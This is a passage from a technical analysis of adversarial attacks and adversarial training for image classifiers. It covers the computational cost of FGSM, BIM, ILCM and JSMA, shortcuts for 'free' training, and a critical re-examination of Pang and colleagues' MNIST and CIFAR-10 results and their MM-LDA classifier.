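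The second explanation is that BIM took many short steps on top of a large overhead. If it took ten steps, each lasted about 0.16 milliseconds and the overhead was about 1.7 milliseconds, which would be most of FGSM's total time. The time for Carlini and Wagner's attack partly supports this explanation. It ran for up to 10,000 steps in each of nine rounds, so at 45 seconds per example a step may have taken as little as 0.5 milliseconds, far less than the 1.9 milliseconds of the single FGSM step. However, the attack may have stopped before its limit, in which case each step took longer, and the batch sizes may have differed between attacks. Ten steps would also leave most of ILCM's extra 0.8 milliseconds unexplained, unless starting a separate forward pass has an overhead of its own.

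Either way, the table does not show that iterating adds almost no time. The number of backward passes is a safer basis for estimating how long BIM takes with a given number of steps.

### Why the JSMA times differ so much

The slowest and fastest JSMA times in the table differ by a factor of about 1,000. Hardware explains little of this, since a laptop produced one of the fastest results. The code, the batching, the network and the limit on iterations all matter more.

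Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans implementation of JSMA 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy. If the 5-second figure came from code with as much room for improvement, a similar speedup would reduce it to 0.1 seconds. Pang and colleagues do not state in either paper which code they used.

In tests by Combey and colleagues, batching gave a speedup of about 16 times on MNIST but only four times on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found that running hundreds of attacks at once made their own Euclidean-distance attack 10 to 100 times faster. They had a parallel version of FGSM but not of JSMA, so they declined to publish exact run times because "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison". The ratio of 15,000 between JSMA and FGSM in the 2017 table may be unfair for the same reason. Pang and colleagues give no batch sizes for the attacks.

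Their table gives further evidence that the code was inefficient. JSMA took 29 seconds for at most 100 iterations, or at least 0.29 seconds per iteration. If Carlini and Wagner's attack ran to its limit of 90,000 steps, it took 0.0005 seconds per step on the same network, almost 600 times less. JSMA's use of ten backward passes per iteration instead of one would explain a factor of ten. The pair search may not explain any of the rest, because the paper describes the one-pixel form of JSMA and says that 100 iterations alter at most 100 pixels, whereas an attack on pairs could alter 200. The remaining factor of about 60 is within the range of speedups that Carlini and Wagner got from parallel code.

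The time per example also depends on the size of the image and the network. The two variants by Combey and colleagues changed between 35 and 39 values on average on both datasets, so they needed almost the same number of rounds on each. But when attacking images one at a time, they took more than 30 times as long per example on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. A CIFAR-10 image has about 15 times as many pairs to score, and the CIFAR-10 network was also much bigger, with seven convolutional layers compared with two in the MNIST network. These timings don't show how much each difference contributed, but they suggest that the 29-second average may combine a long time on CIFAR-10 with a short one on MNIST.

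The iteration limit is the hardest factor to judge. The 2017 paper gives a limit of 100, but the 2018 paper doesn't give one. A lower limit in the later experiments could explain the drop from 29 to 5 seconds, but so could faster code or larger steps. An attack that adds more to each pixel may need fewer iterations, and neither paper gives the ε used when timing JSMA.

### How much of the work is avoidable?

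Two shortcuts remove most of the computation without changing which pixels JSMA selects. Both are derived from the formulas, and none of the timings above measures their effect.

The first shortcut reduces the ten backward passes to two. For each pixel, JSMA needs only α for the target class and the sum β for all the others. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives,

βᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ = ∂(Σⱼ≠ₜ Zⱼ)/∂xᵢ.

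The program can therefore add the logits of the other classes first and differentiate the total once. One backward pass from the target's logit gives α for every pixel, and a second from the total gives β. In the worked example with target class 2, the logits of classes 1 and 3 add up to 2x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄. The derivatives of this sum are 0, 2, 2 and −1, the same β values as before.

Carlini and Wagner write the saliency map in nearly this form. They sum the derivatives over all classes and then subtract α, which also takes only two passes if the program sums the class outputs before differentiating. This helps more as the number of classes grows, and a network with 1,000 classes would need two passes instead of 1,000. The shortcut also works for the probability-weighted map of Combey and colleagues if the program treats the current probabilities as fixed weights when it differentiates the weighted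 sum.

The second shortcut applies when JSMA uses probabilities instead of logits, and it removes the pair search. With probabilities, β is always −α, so the score of a pair p and q becomes

−(αₚ + α_q)(βₚ + β_q) = (αₚ + α_q)²,

and the pair qualifies if αₚ + α_q is positive. The best pair is simply the two pixels with the largest α, which are normally both positive. Finding them takes one pass through a list of 784 numbers on MNIST, where the full search scores 306,936 pairs. The program also needs no table of pairs, so memory no longer restricts the batch in the same way.

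In the worked example, this picks pixels 1 and 3, the same pair that the full search found. Changing them made the classifier predict class 2.

JSMA with probabilities needs only one backward pass per round. The derivative of log Fₜ is the derivative of Fₜ divided by Fₜ, and dividing every entry by the same positive number does not change their order. This version therefore picks the two pixels where the gradient of the loss for class t is most negative. In the worked example, that gradient is (−0.815, 1.941, −0.563, 0.500), so it again picks pixels 1 and 3. ILCM computes the same kind of gradient, with the least likely class as the target, but it changes every pixel a little, while JSMA changes two pixels a lot.

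Using the loss should also prevent a rounding error. Carlini and Wagner explain that defensively distilled networks produce probabilities so extreme that their derivatives round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Standard code computes the cross-entropy loss from the logits, which usually avoids this.

With logits, β is not tied to α, so the pixels with the two largest α values may not form the best pair. In the worked example these are pixels 1 and 3, a pair that the logit map rejects. A program can still shorten the search by dropping any pixel for which two others each have an α at least as high and a β at least as low. One of those two can always replace the dropped pixel in a pair without lowering the score. The program can find the pixels to drop by sorting the list by α and scanning it once. In the worked example this removes pixel 2 and cuts the number of pairs from six to three. How much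 it would save on real images is an open question.

Carlini and Wagner's results can be used to estimate the effect of these shortcuts on a whole example. For a target class chosen at random on MNIST, JSMA changed an average of 56 pixels with logits and 45 with probabilities, or 28 and about 23 rounds of two pixels. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 58 with logits and 110 with probabilities, or 29 and 55 rounds if each round changes two of the values they counted.

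| Version of JSMA | Backward passes, MNIST | Backward passes, CIFAR-10 | Pair search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, full Jacobian | 280 | 290 | yes |
| Logits, summed first | 56 | 58 | yes |
| Probabilities, one gradient | 23 | 55 | no |

An efficient JSMA would therefore need about as many backward passes as the 40-step PGD that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, and about eight times as many as their 7-step version on CIFAR-10. That is still a disadvantage, but far smaller than the factors of several thousand in the 2017 table. JSMA takes 5 or 29 seconds per example more because of its implementation than because of the algorithm.

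### Harder examples take longer

Even an efficient JSMA would take longer on some images than on others, because it stops when the network predicts the target class, and some images start farther from that class. FGSM, BIM and ILCM run for a fixed number of steps whether or not they succeed.

JSMA's running time depends heavily on the target class. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA with logits changed 20 pixels on average for the easiest target of each image, 56 for a random target and 180 for the hardest. At two pixels per round, that means 10, 28 and 90 rounds, so the hardest target takes nine times as many rounds as the easiest. The range on CIFAR-10 was similar, from 20 to 150 pixels. A trainer could save time by always choosing the easiest target, but finding it may take several attacks.

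Failed attacks take the longest because they normally run until they reach their limit. In Combey and colleagues' experiments on the MNIST test images, JSMA reached its target 87.34% of the time, and the successful attacks changed 44.63 pixels on average, which took about 22 rounds. Failures were 13% of the attacks, but if each one ran for the full 56 rounds, they took up 27% of all the rounds. A failed attack may still make the network misclassify the image as some other class, but JSMA keeps working towards the chosen one.

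JSMA should therefore be slower on a network that resists it better, which would be a drawback in online training, where the network is supposed to become more robust over time. In the 2017 timings, however, Pang and colleagues found that JSMA took 20 seconds on the network trained with reverse cross-entropy and 29 on the ordinary one, even though the first was more accurate under the attack. They do not comment on the difference. The attack may sometimes have stopped early because no pixel met the conditions of the saliency map.

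Combey and colleagues note that a batch stops only when all its images have finished, so the slowest image determines how long the batch takes. They report that JSMA and their two faster variants all took about 250 seconds with batches of 1,000. Such similar times would be expected if even a few attacks in each batch run to the limit of 56 rounds. The average attack, counting failures, needs only about 27 rounds, so roughly half of the processor's work goes to images that have already finished. A program could avoid this by replacing each finished image with a new one.

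## What does the choice of attack add to a whole training run?

The time that an attack adds to training is the product of three numbers:

added time = training steps × adversarial examples per step × seconds per example

The training schedule sets the first two, and the third depends on the attack, the network and the hardware. The formula gives the time on one processor, but several processors can share the work because attacks on different images are independent.

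### The 2018 fine-tuning schedule

Pang and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for 10,000 steps on MNIST and 30,000 on CIFAR-10, with half of the images adversarial. They do not give the batch size, so the estimates here assume 128, which means 64 adversarial examples per step. Every online total is proportional to the batch size, so batches of 64 would halve the totals.

Under this assumption, online generation needs 640,000 adversarial examples on MNIST and 1.92 million on CIFAR-10. The table multiplies these numbers by the timings from the previous section, including both published averages for JSMA.

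| Attack | Seconds per example | Online, MNIST | Online, CIFAR-10 | Offline, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0019 | 20 minutes | 61 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| BIM | 0.0033 | 35 minutes | 106 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| ILCM | 0.0041 | 44 minutes | 131 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| JSMA, 2018 timing | 5 | 37 days | 111 days | 2.9 days |
| JSMA, 2017 timing | 29 | 215 days | 644 days | 17 days |

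At 5 seconds per example, generating the JSMA examples for each weight update would take 320 seconds. With FGSM, it takes about an eighth of a second. Using BIM instead of FGSM adds 15 minutes to the training run on MNIST and 45 minutes on CIFAR-10, at whatever number of steps these timings used. On this schedule, the difference in computing time is therefore little reason to prefer one gradient-sign attack to another.

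### Offline generation takes days instead of months

The time added by offline generation is the number of stored examples times the seconds per example. Generating one JSMA example for each of the 50,000 training images takes 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, for each value of ε. The online run takes longer only because it attacks each image repeatedly, about 13 times on average on MNIST and 38 times on CIFAR-10.

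The 2018 text suggests that Pang and colleagues generated their examples offline, but it does not specify how many they made or whether they ever replaced them as the weights changed. They fine-tuned separately for three values of ε, and once with ε drawn at random between 0.02 and 0.20. For JSMA, that would mean at least four sets of examples per dataset, or eight in all, which would take about 23 days to generate on one P100.

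"Inefficient" is a fair description of JSMA training at 5 seconds per example, but generating the examples offline was feasible. Pang and colleagues used JSMA to test two networks at three values of ε on both datasets, which took about a week of processor time if they attacked all 10,000 test images each time. Other researchers also accepted training runs of several days. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, say that the 7-step PGD training of Mądry and colleagues takes about four days on a Titan X graphics processor for one CIFAR-10 network. A set of JSMA examples for one ε would have taken less time.

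### Do measured training runs fit the formula?

The formula implies that training time grows linearly with the number of attack steps. Shafahi and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, fit this. Normal training took 811 minutes, training with 2-step PGD took 2,053 and training with 7-step PGD took 5,157. The two PGD runs differ by five steps, so each step adds about 621 minutes. Subtracting the time for two steps from the 2-step run leaves about 811 minutes, which matches the time for normal training.

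The time each attack step takes, relative to normal training, is less regular. Shafahi and colleagues give a rule of thumb that training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as normal training, because each step takes about as much as a weight update. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses the same count: 2 passes per batch for FGSM and 11 for 10-step PGD. Measured training times are lower than these counts suggest.

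In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) timed full training runs on CIFAR-10 with two V100 processors. Each run lasted 155 epochs (passes through the training set), with a batch size of 128.

| Run | Normal training | With PGD | Steps | Measured ratio | K + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 780 minutes | 5,418 minutes | 7 | 6.9 | 8 |
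| Same team, CIFAR-100 | 811 minutes | 5,157 minutes | 7 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 1.1 hours | 6.8 hours | 10 | 6.2 | 11 |
| Same team, WideResNet-28x10 | 2.2 hours | 14.7 hours | 10 | 6.7 | 11 |

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) directly compares single-step with multi-step training. On CIFAR-10 with a Wide-Resnet, on unspecified hardware, an epoch took 267 seconds with FGSM and 704 seconds with 7-step PGD. The PGD epoch therefore took 2.6 times as long, rather than the four times expected from the K + 1 rule. If epoch time grows linearly with the number of attack steps, each step takes about 73 seconds and everything else takes about 194 seconds.

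Attack steps take less time than the rule predicts, probably for two reasons. An attack step can skip the gradients for the weights, which a training step has to compute. An epoch also includes work that the attack does not repeat, such as loading and preparing the images.

These runs also provide a check on the times in milliseconds in the first table. The 73 seconds per step in Chan and colleagues' runs is about 1.5 milliseconds per image. In Gupta and colleagues' WideResNet runs, a step took about 0.6 milliseconds per image on the two processors together. Both networks are many times larger than Pang and colleagues' Resnet-32, yet one FGSM step on Resnet-32 took longer, at 1.9 milliseconds. Some of that time was probably overhead. If so, the 20 and 61 minutes for FGSM are too high.

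The JSMA totals are probably much further off. Based on the pass counts in the previous section, an efficient JSMA that uses probabilities would need about 23 backward passes per example on MNIST and 55 on CIFAR-10. If each pass took as long as generating a whole FGSM example, online generation would add about 8 hours on MNIST and 2.3 days on CIFAR-10, instead of 37 and 111 days. This estimate uses only pass counts and assumes that the program attacks images in full batches.

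### More processors and older examples

In *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Bhat, Tsipras and Madry (2019) reduced the time for a training run on MNIST from 4 hours to 9 minutes. They used a small network with two convolutional layers, batches of 128 and 60,000 training steps.

Reducing PGD from 40 steps to 8 cut training time by about a factor of five, and robust accuracy stayed at around 90%. Using eight graphics processors, of an unspecified model, cut the time by slightly more than another factor of five. Seven of them generated adversarial examples and put them in a queue, while the eighth took batches from the queue and updated the weights. This second change shortened the run but did not reduce the computation, since eight processors running for 9 minutes use 72 processor-minutes, whereas the 8-step run on one processor took about 48.

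Gupta and colleagues also trained a very similar network on MNIST with 40-step PGD. Their run took 2.2 hours on one V100. The baseline in Bhat and colleagues' study took 4 hours, but it processed about 1.6 times as many images, which accounts for most of the difference.

As with offline generation, the queue's examples are out of date by the time the trainer uses them. To measure the effect, Bhat and colleagues trained networks on examples that were always a fixed number of steps old. Robust accuracy stayed at about 90% with delays of up to 32 steps, but fell to around 5% with longer delays. This happened because the networks learned to classify the old examples correctly but remained vulnerable to new ones. However, one network with a delay of 64 steps recovered about halfway through a run of 300,000 steps.

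In offline fine-tuning on the 2018 schedule, the stored examples are 10,000 or 30,000 steps old by the end. The comparison isn't exact because Bhat and colleagues trained from random weights, which change quickly at first, whereas Pang and colleagues started from trained networks. But the experiment makes it doubtful that 2.9 days of offline JSMA would give the same robustness as online training.

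### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to remove almost all of the added time. Ordinary adversarial training uses one backward pass to compute the gradient for the pixels and another to compute the gradient for the weights. Their algorithm computes both in the same pass, because the pass for the weights already propagates derivatives back through nearly the whole network, and continuing to the pixels takes little extra work.

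1. Take a batch of images and add the current change δ to them.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient.
4. Add ε times the sign of the second gradient to δ, and clip δ so that no value exceeds ε.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until the batch has had m rounds in total, then move to the next batch and start from the δ left over from the last one.

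Each pass updates δ only once, so the repeats are necessary to build up a multi-step attack. Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of weight updates the same.

On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for normal training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8 grey levels was 46.8%, and accuracy on normal images was 86.0%. The PGD-trained network reached 45.8% and 87.3%, respectively. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.9%, so the repeats are essential.

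Free training did less well on ImageNet. With m = 4 on a workstation with four P100s, it took 3,016 minutes, compared with 10,435 for 2-step PGD training, but it produced a less robust network, with 32.8% accuracy against 10-step PGD compared with 37.2%. Gupta and colleagues add that finding a good value of m may take several runs, which offsets part of the time saved.

The method suits FGSM and BIM because they use the same gradient as the weight update, that of the loss on the true label. If a pixel moves the wrong way, or starts with a change left over from another image, a later sign step can also move it back. ILCM fits less well because it uses the gradient of the loss on the least likely class, which would need a separate backward pass.

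JSMA is the attack least suited to free adversarial training. It needs derivatives of the class outputs for a chosen target, which the backward pass for the training loss does not provide. It also changes only two pixels per round, so eight repeats would change at most 16, while an MNIST example with a random target needs about 50. Adding repeats is not a simple solution, because Shafahi and colleagues found that accuracy on normal images falls sharply when the number of repeats, m, is large. And because JSMA never reverses a change, it would keep changes to pixels that it chose for earlier weights, or even for another image.

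### Training times in 2025 and 2026

On current hardware and with smaller networks, a full PGD training run can take less than an hour. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports 36.6 minutes for CIFAR-100 and 230 minutes for Tiny-ImageNet-200, both with a PreActResNet-18. The 5,157 minutes that Shafahi and colleagues reported in 2019 is about 140 times as long as the CIFAR-100 run, partly because they used a much larger network.

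The attack still makes training much slower. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), a ResNet-50 epoch on an RTX 4090D took 19.25 seconds with normal images and 123.85 seconds with 20-step PGD. That is 6.4 times as long, well below the factor of 21 given by the K + 1 rule. At that speed, a 100-epoch run takes about 3.4 hours.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) models the time per epoch as a fixed time plus a constant time for each PGD step, which is linear, as in the earlier runs. It predicts 13.4 seconds for 3-step training, and its other figures imply about 110 seconds for 40 steps. Each step therefore adds about 2.6 seconds to a fixed 5.5 seconds.

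Several recent methods keep the same attack and reduce the other two factors in the formula. One way is to attack during fewer training steps. Gupta and colleagues trained on normal images first and switched to PGD examples later, which cut their WideResNet run from 14.7 to 7.8 hours and raised robust accuracy from 48.5% to 49.7%. *Ignition Phase* estimates that replacing the first 10 to 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with normal ones saves 8% to 25% of training time.

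The other way to reduce training time is to attack fewer images per step. The sample-selection method of 2026 reduced the CIFAR-100 run from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes at a selection ratio of 20%. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) reports a smaller reduction on CIFAR-10, from 256 to 199 minutes, and calls it nearly twofold, but the times give a factor of about 1.3. Selection reduces only the time spent on attacks, and the run still needs time to update the weights and choose the images.

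## What did the direct comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 find?

The comparison by Pang and colleagues gave nearly opposite results on its two datasets. On MNIST, training on ILCM examples helped most, raising accuracy under ILCM from 20.9% to 88.8% at ε = 0.12. On CIFAR-10, the same training left accuracy under ILCM close to zero. Training on FGSM examples did little on MNIST but appeared to work almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, although the 91.7% accuracy there at the largest ε is implausibly high.

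The researchers were mainly interested in a new kind of classifier, and they trained ordinary networks on adversarial examples as strong baselines for it. Their design leaves gaps in the comparison between the attacks.

### Twenty-four fine-tuned networks

Pang and colleagues first trained a plain Resnet-32 on normal images, for 20,000 steps on MNIST and 90,000 on CIFAR-10. It misclassified 0.38% of the normal MNIST test images and 7.13% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Their 2017 paper on detection reports the same step counts and error rates for a plain Resnet-32, so its other training settings probably apply here too: stochastic gradient descent with momentum, batches of 128, and random crops and flips of the CIFAR-10 images.

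They then fine-tuned these networks in two ways on the mix of normal and adversarial images. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, stayed at 0.01 throughout.

- Specific Adversarial Training (SAT) uses one attack at one value of ε. The test uses the same attack at the same ε.
- Hybrid Adversarial Training (HAT) uses one attack but draws ε at random between 0.02 and 0.20. The test uses the same attack at each of three fixed values.

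SAT therefore needs a separate network for each combination of attack and ε, or nine per dataset, while HAT needs one per attack, or three per dataset. The paper doesn't report accuracy on normal images for any of the 24 fine-tuned networks, so how much of that accuracy they lost is unknown.

The paper assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the weights of the network under attack, so the researchers presumably made new test examples against each fine-tuned network. The very low CIFAR-10 scores fit this, because a network trained for 30,000 steps on examples made against its old weights would normally do well on more examples of the same kind.

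### MNIST: large gains from ILCM, and some losses

The table gives the percentage of attacked MNIST test images that each network classified correctly.

| ε | Network | FGSM | BIM | ILCM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Plain | 93.6 | 87.9 | 94.8 | 92.9 |
| 0.04 | SAT | 86.7 | 68.5 | 98.4 | – |
| 0.04 | HAT | 88.7 | 96.3 | 99.8 | – |
| 0.12 | Plain | 28.1 | 3.4 | 20.9 | 56.0 |
| 0.12 | SAT | 40.5 | 8.7 | 88.8 | – |
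| 0.12 | HAT | 40.3 | 40.1 | 92.6 | – |
| 0.20 | Plain | 15.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 25.6 |
| 0.20 | SAT | 17.3 | 1.1 | 69.4 | – |
| 0.20 | HAT | 10.1 | 10.5 | 46.1 | – |

The JSMA column has no figures for SAT or HAT because Pang and colleagues used this slow attack only for testing.

ILCM is the only attack for which training raised accuracy at every ε under both methods. FGSM training raised accuracy by about 12 points at ε = 0.12, but otherwise changed it little or lowered it. Pang and colleagues' MNIST results for ILCM run counter to their statement, which cites earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues, that adversarial training is less effective against multi-step attacks such as BIM and ILCM.

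The strangest results are the drops in accuracy at ε = 0.04. SAT reduced accuracy under FGSM from 93.6% to 86.7%, and under BIM from 87.9% to 68.5%. Each network was trained on examples from the same attack it was tested against, yet it was less accurate than a network without adversarial training. Sampling error can't explain this, since the standard error is below half a percentage point if the researchers attacked all 10,000 test images. Variation between training runs might explain it, but the paper reports no repeated runs.

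The training procedure is a more likely cause than the attacks. With BIM at ε = 0.04, the SAT network scored 68.5% and the HAT network 96.3%. Both were trained and tested on BIM examples, so the 28-point difference comes from the choice of ε in training or from chance. Fine-tuning at a constant learning rate may also have moved the weights away from a good solution while the stored examples went out of date.

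HAT did better than SAT for BIM at all three strengths, but for ILCM it did worse at ε = 0.20, with 46.1% against SAT's 69.4%. HAT's training range ends at ε = 0.20, so nearly all of its training examples were weaker than those in the test.

Another suspicious result is that the HAT network for ILCM classified 99.8% of attacked images correctly at ε = 0.04, which is higher than the plain network's 99.62% on unattacked images. Perhaps fine-tuning made the network slightly better at classifying digits, but an attack that leaves accuracy this high is also a very easy test.

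### CIFAR-10: failure under BIM and ILCM, and an implausible success

| ε | Network | FGSM | BIM | ILCM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Plain | 20.0 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 65.6 |
| 0.04 | SAT | 24.4 | 7.0 | 0.4 | – |
| 0.04 | HAT | 30.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 | – |
| 0.12 | Plain | 10.2 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 20.5 |
| 0.12 | SAT | 88.2 | 6.9 | 0.1 | – |
| 0.12 | HAT | 44.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | – |
| 0.20 | Plain | 10.7 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
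| 0.20 | SAT | 91.7 | 9.4 | 0.0 | – |
| 0.20 | HAT | 40.7 | 6.0 | 0.2 | – |

No network trained on BIM or ILCM reached the 10% accuracy expected from guessing at random among the ten classes. The best result was 9.4%. For ILCM at the two larger values of ε, both kinds of training lowered a score that was already below 1%.

Under FGSM, the SAT scores rise with the strength of the attack, from 24.4% to 88.2% to 91.7%. A single network's real robustness can't rise this way, because every change allowed at ε = 0.04 is also allowed at ε = 0.20. The three scores come from different networks, so they could still reflect real robustness, but only if the third network were also at least 91.7% robust at ε = 0.04. The network trained for that strength scored 24.4%.

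The HAT scores avoid this problem because all three come from the same network. FGSM made that network misclassify 69.7% of the test images at ε = 0.04 but only 55.9% at ε = 0.12. For at least 13.8% of the images, then, an adversarial example existed within the smaller limit, but FGSM failed to find one within the larger limit. The attack had stopped working properly on this network, for reasons covered in the discussion of single-step training.

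A later experiment by members of the same group gives an idea of what score is believable. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a Resnet-32 on 10-step PGD examples with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels (ε = 0.031). The network correctly classified 80.9% of normal CIFAR-10 images, 53.9% under 50-step PGD at 8 grey levels, and 21.5% at 16. The 2018 network supposedly scored 91.7% at 51 grey levels, which is higher than the later network's score on normal images.

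The same experiment shows that the failures under BIM were avoidable at the smallest ε, 0.04. This is about 10 grey levels, where the PGD-trained network should score between 21.5% and 53.9%. The BIM-trained network of 2018 scored 7.0%. The architectures were nearly the same and the attacks were closely related, so the difference most likely comes from how Pang and colleagues trained their network in 2018. The evidence is weaker at ε = 0.12 and 0.20, because even the PGD-trained network had already lost most of its accuracy at 16 grey levels.

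Across both datasets, adversarial training raised accuracy in 27 of the 36 cells and lowered it in nine. The gain exceeded ten points in 13 of the 27, but five of those are the dubious FGSM results on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues' conclusion that both methods effectively strengthened the baselines is somewhat more favorable than these results support.

### Why these figures do not rank the attacks

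Comparing FGSM, BIM and ILCM as training attacks at a single ε would take nine tests, with each of the three SAT networks tested under all three attacks. Pang and colleagues report only the three in which each network is tested under the attack it was trained on.

The six missing results matter because the tests differ in difficulty. On MNIST at ε = 0.12, the SAT network trained and tested with ILCM scored 88.8%, compared with 40.5% for FGSM and 8.7% for BIM. But BIM was also the hardest test for the plain network, which scored 3.4% under BIM, 20.9% under ILCM and 28.1% under FGSM. The BIM-trained network may well be the most robust of the three. The table does not rule out that it would score far above 40.5% under FGSM, or that the ILCM-trained network would drop close to zero under BIM.

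Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running many attacks and counting an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. The plain network faced all four attacks, so its score under this rule can be no higher than the lowest in its row, which is 0.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.04. The SAT and HAT networks were tested only against the attack they had trained on, so their score against that attack is the only upper limit.

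Pang and colleagues also did not test the adversarially trained networks against any stronger attack. They ran Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack only on the plain network and their new classifier, because no known method, including adversarial training, could then defend against it effectively when the attacker knew the weights.

The choice of ε further limits the results. The paper defines an adversarial example as one that people cannot tell apart from the original. The changes at ε = 0.12 and 0.20 are visible, so only the examples at 0.04 meet this definition. At 0.04, training also made the least difference on CIFAR-10 and did the most damage on MNIST.

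### The classifier that the baselines served

The new classifier is a Max-Mahalanobis linear discriminant analysis network, or MM-LDA. Like any deep classifier, it first turns the image x into a list of features, z. An ordinary network then learns a final layer that computes the logits from z. In MM-LDA, Pang and colleagues replace that layer with one fixed point per class in the space of features, called a centre and written μₖ. They place the centres as far apart as possible, which for three classes gives the corners of an equilateral triangle and for four a regular tetrahedron. With equally common classes, the probability of class k is

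p(k|x) = exp(−½‖z − μₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−½‖z − μⱼ‖²),

so the network predicts the class whose centre is nearest.

The argument for robustness is geometrical. If the features of each class are normally distributed around its centre, a typical image's distance from the boundary between two classes is about half the distance between their centres. Spreading the centres therefore gives every class the widest margin. But this margin is a distance between features, whereas an attacker changes pixels, and the theorem doesn't limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the features.

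MM-LDA misclassified 0.35% of normal MNIST images and 8.04% of normal CIFAR-10 images, close to the plain network's error rates. Its accuracy under attack looked far better than any achieved with adversarial training.

| Dataset | ε | FGSM | BIM | ILCM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.04 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| MNIST | 0.12 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
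| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 70.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 42.5 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 31.2 | 91.8 |

Only two baselines beat it: the HAT network for ILCM on MNIST at ε = 0.04, and the implausible SAT network for FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.20.

Results in the 2018 paper already suggested that BIM was missing adversarial examples close to the original images. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled MM-LDA nearly 100% of the time, and on CIFAR-10 the average change it needed was 2.80 grey levels, measured as a root mean square over all values in the image. BIM at ε = 0.04 could change every value by up to 10 grey levels, yet the network still classified 91.2% of the images correctly. The two measures aren't equivalent, because Carlini and Wagner's attack may change a few values by more than 10 grey levels.

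### What later attacks did to it

The same group, Pang and colleagues, retested MM-LDA on CIFAR-10 in 2019. They used 50-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8 grey levels, slightly below the smallest ε used in 2018. Under the untargeted attack, MM-LDA's accuracy was 9.7%, compared with 3.6% for a plain Resnet-32. Under the targeted attack, both networks scored at most 1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them, reduced MM-LDA's accuracy to 13.2%. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 4.2 times as large a change for MM-LDA as for the plain network in 2018, but only about 1.4 times as large in the retest.

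A calculation from the formula above suggests why FGSM and BIM had failed. Pang and colleagues gave each centre a squared length of 100, so with ten classes the squared distance between any two centres is about 222. For an image whose features lie exactly on the right centre, each wrong class has a probability of about e⁻¹¹¹, or 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero and the probability of the true class to one. The gradient of the loss on the true label is then exactly zero. FGSM and BIM use the sign of this gradient to change the image, and the sign is also zero, so they return the image unchanged.

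ILCM avoids the problem because it uses the loss on the least likely class, whose gradient stays large. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where ILCM was by far the most successful of the four attacks. The rounding would affect some images more than others, because features rarely lie exactly on their centre. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is correct, the problem is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples that still exist.

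In 2019 Pang and colleagues also proposed a successor to MM-LDA, the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which drops the softmax and directly penalises the squared distance between features and the correct centre. They argued that MM-LDA's softmax loss depends only on the logits' relative values, so training can lower it by pushing features outwards instead of gathering them around the centres. On CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels, models trained with the new loss scored 24.8% under untargeted 50-step PGD and 26.6% under the targeted version.

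In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke the successor and twelve other published defences, each with an attack designed for that defence. They included the successor partly because it strengthened the 2018 method, so they expected it to be a strong candidate. Its largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200, which makes the model hard to attack with the usual cross-entropy loss. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then discarded the softmax and minimised the squared distance ‖z − μᵢ‖² to the centre of every wrong class i in turn, which reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 to below 0.5%.

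Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation included no attacks adapted to the defence, but the 2019 paper describes such attacks, including a targeted one that minimises the distance to the centre of the target class. Aiming at all nine wrong classes instead of one may explain part of the difference between 26.6% and 0.5%.

### What this implies for the trained networks

Tramèr and colleagues did not attack MM-LDA or the SAT and HAT networks, which are ordinary softmax classifiers without fixed centres. The new classifier's failure is therefore not direct evidence about the baselines. But it shows that the attacks Pang and colleagues used in 2018 could miss most of the adversarial examples near an image, which affects high and low scores differently.

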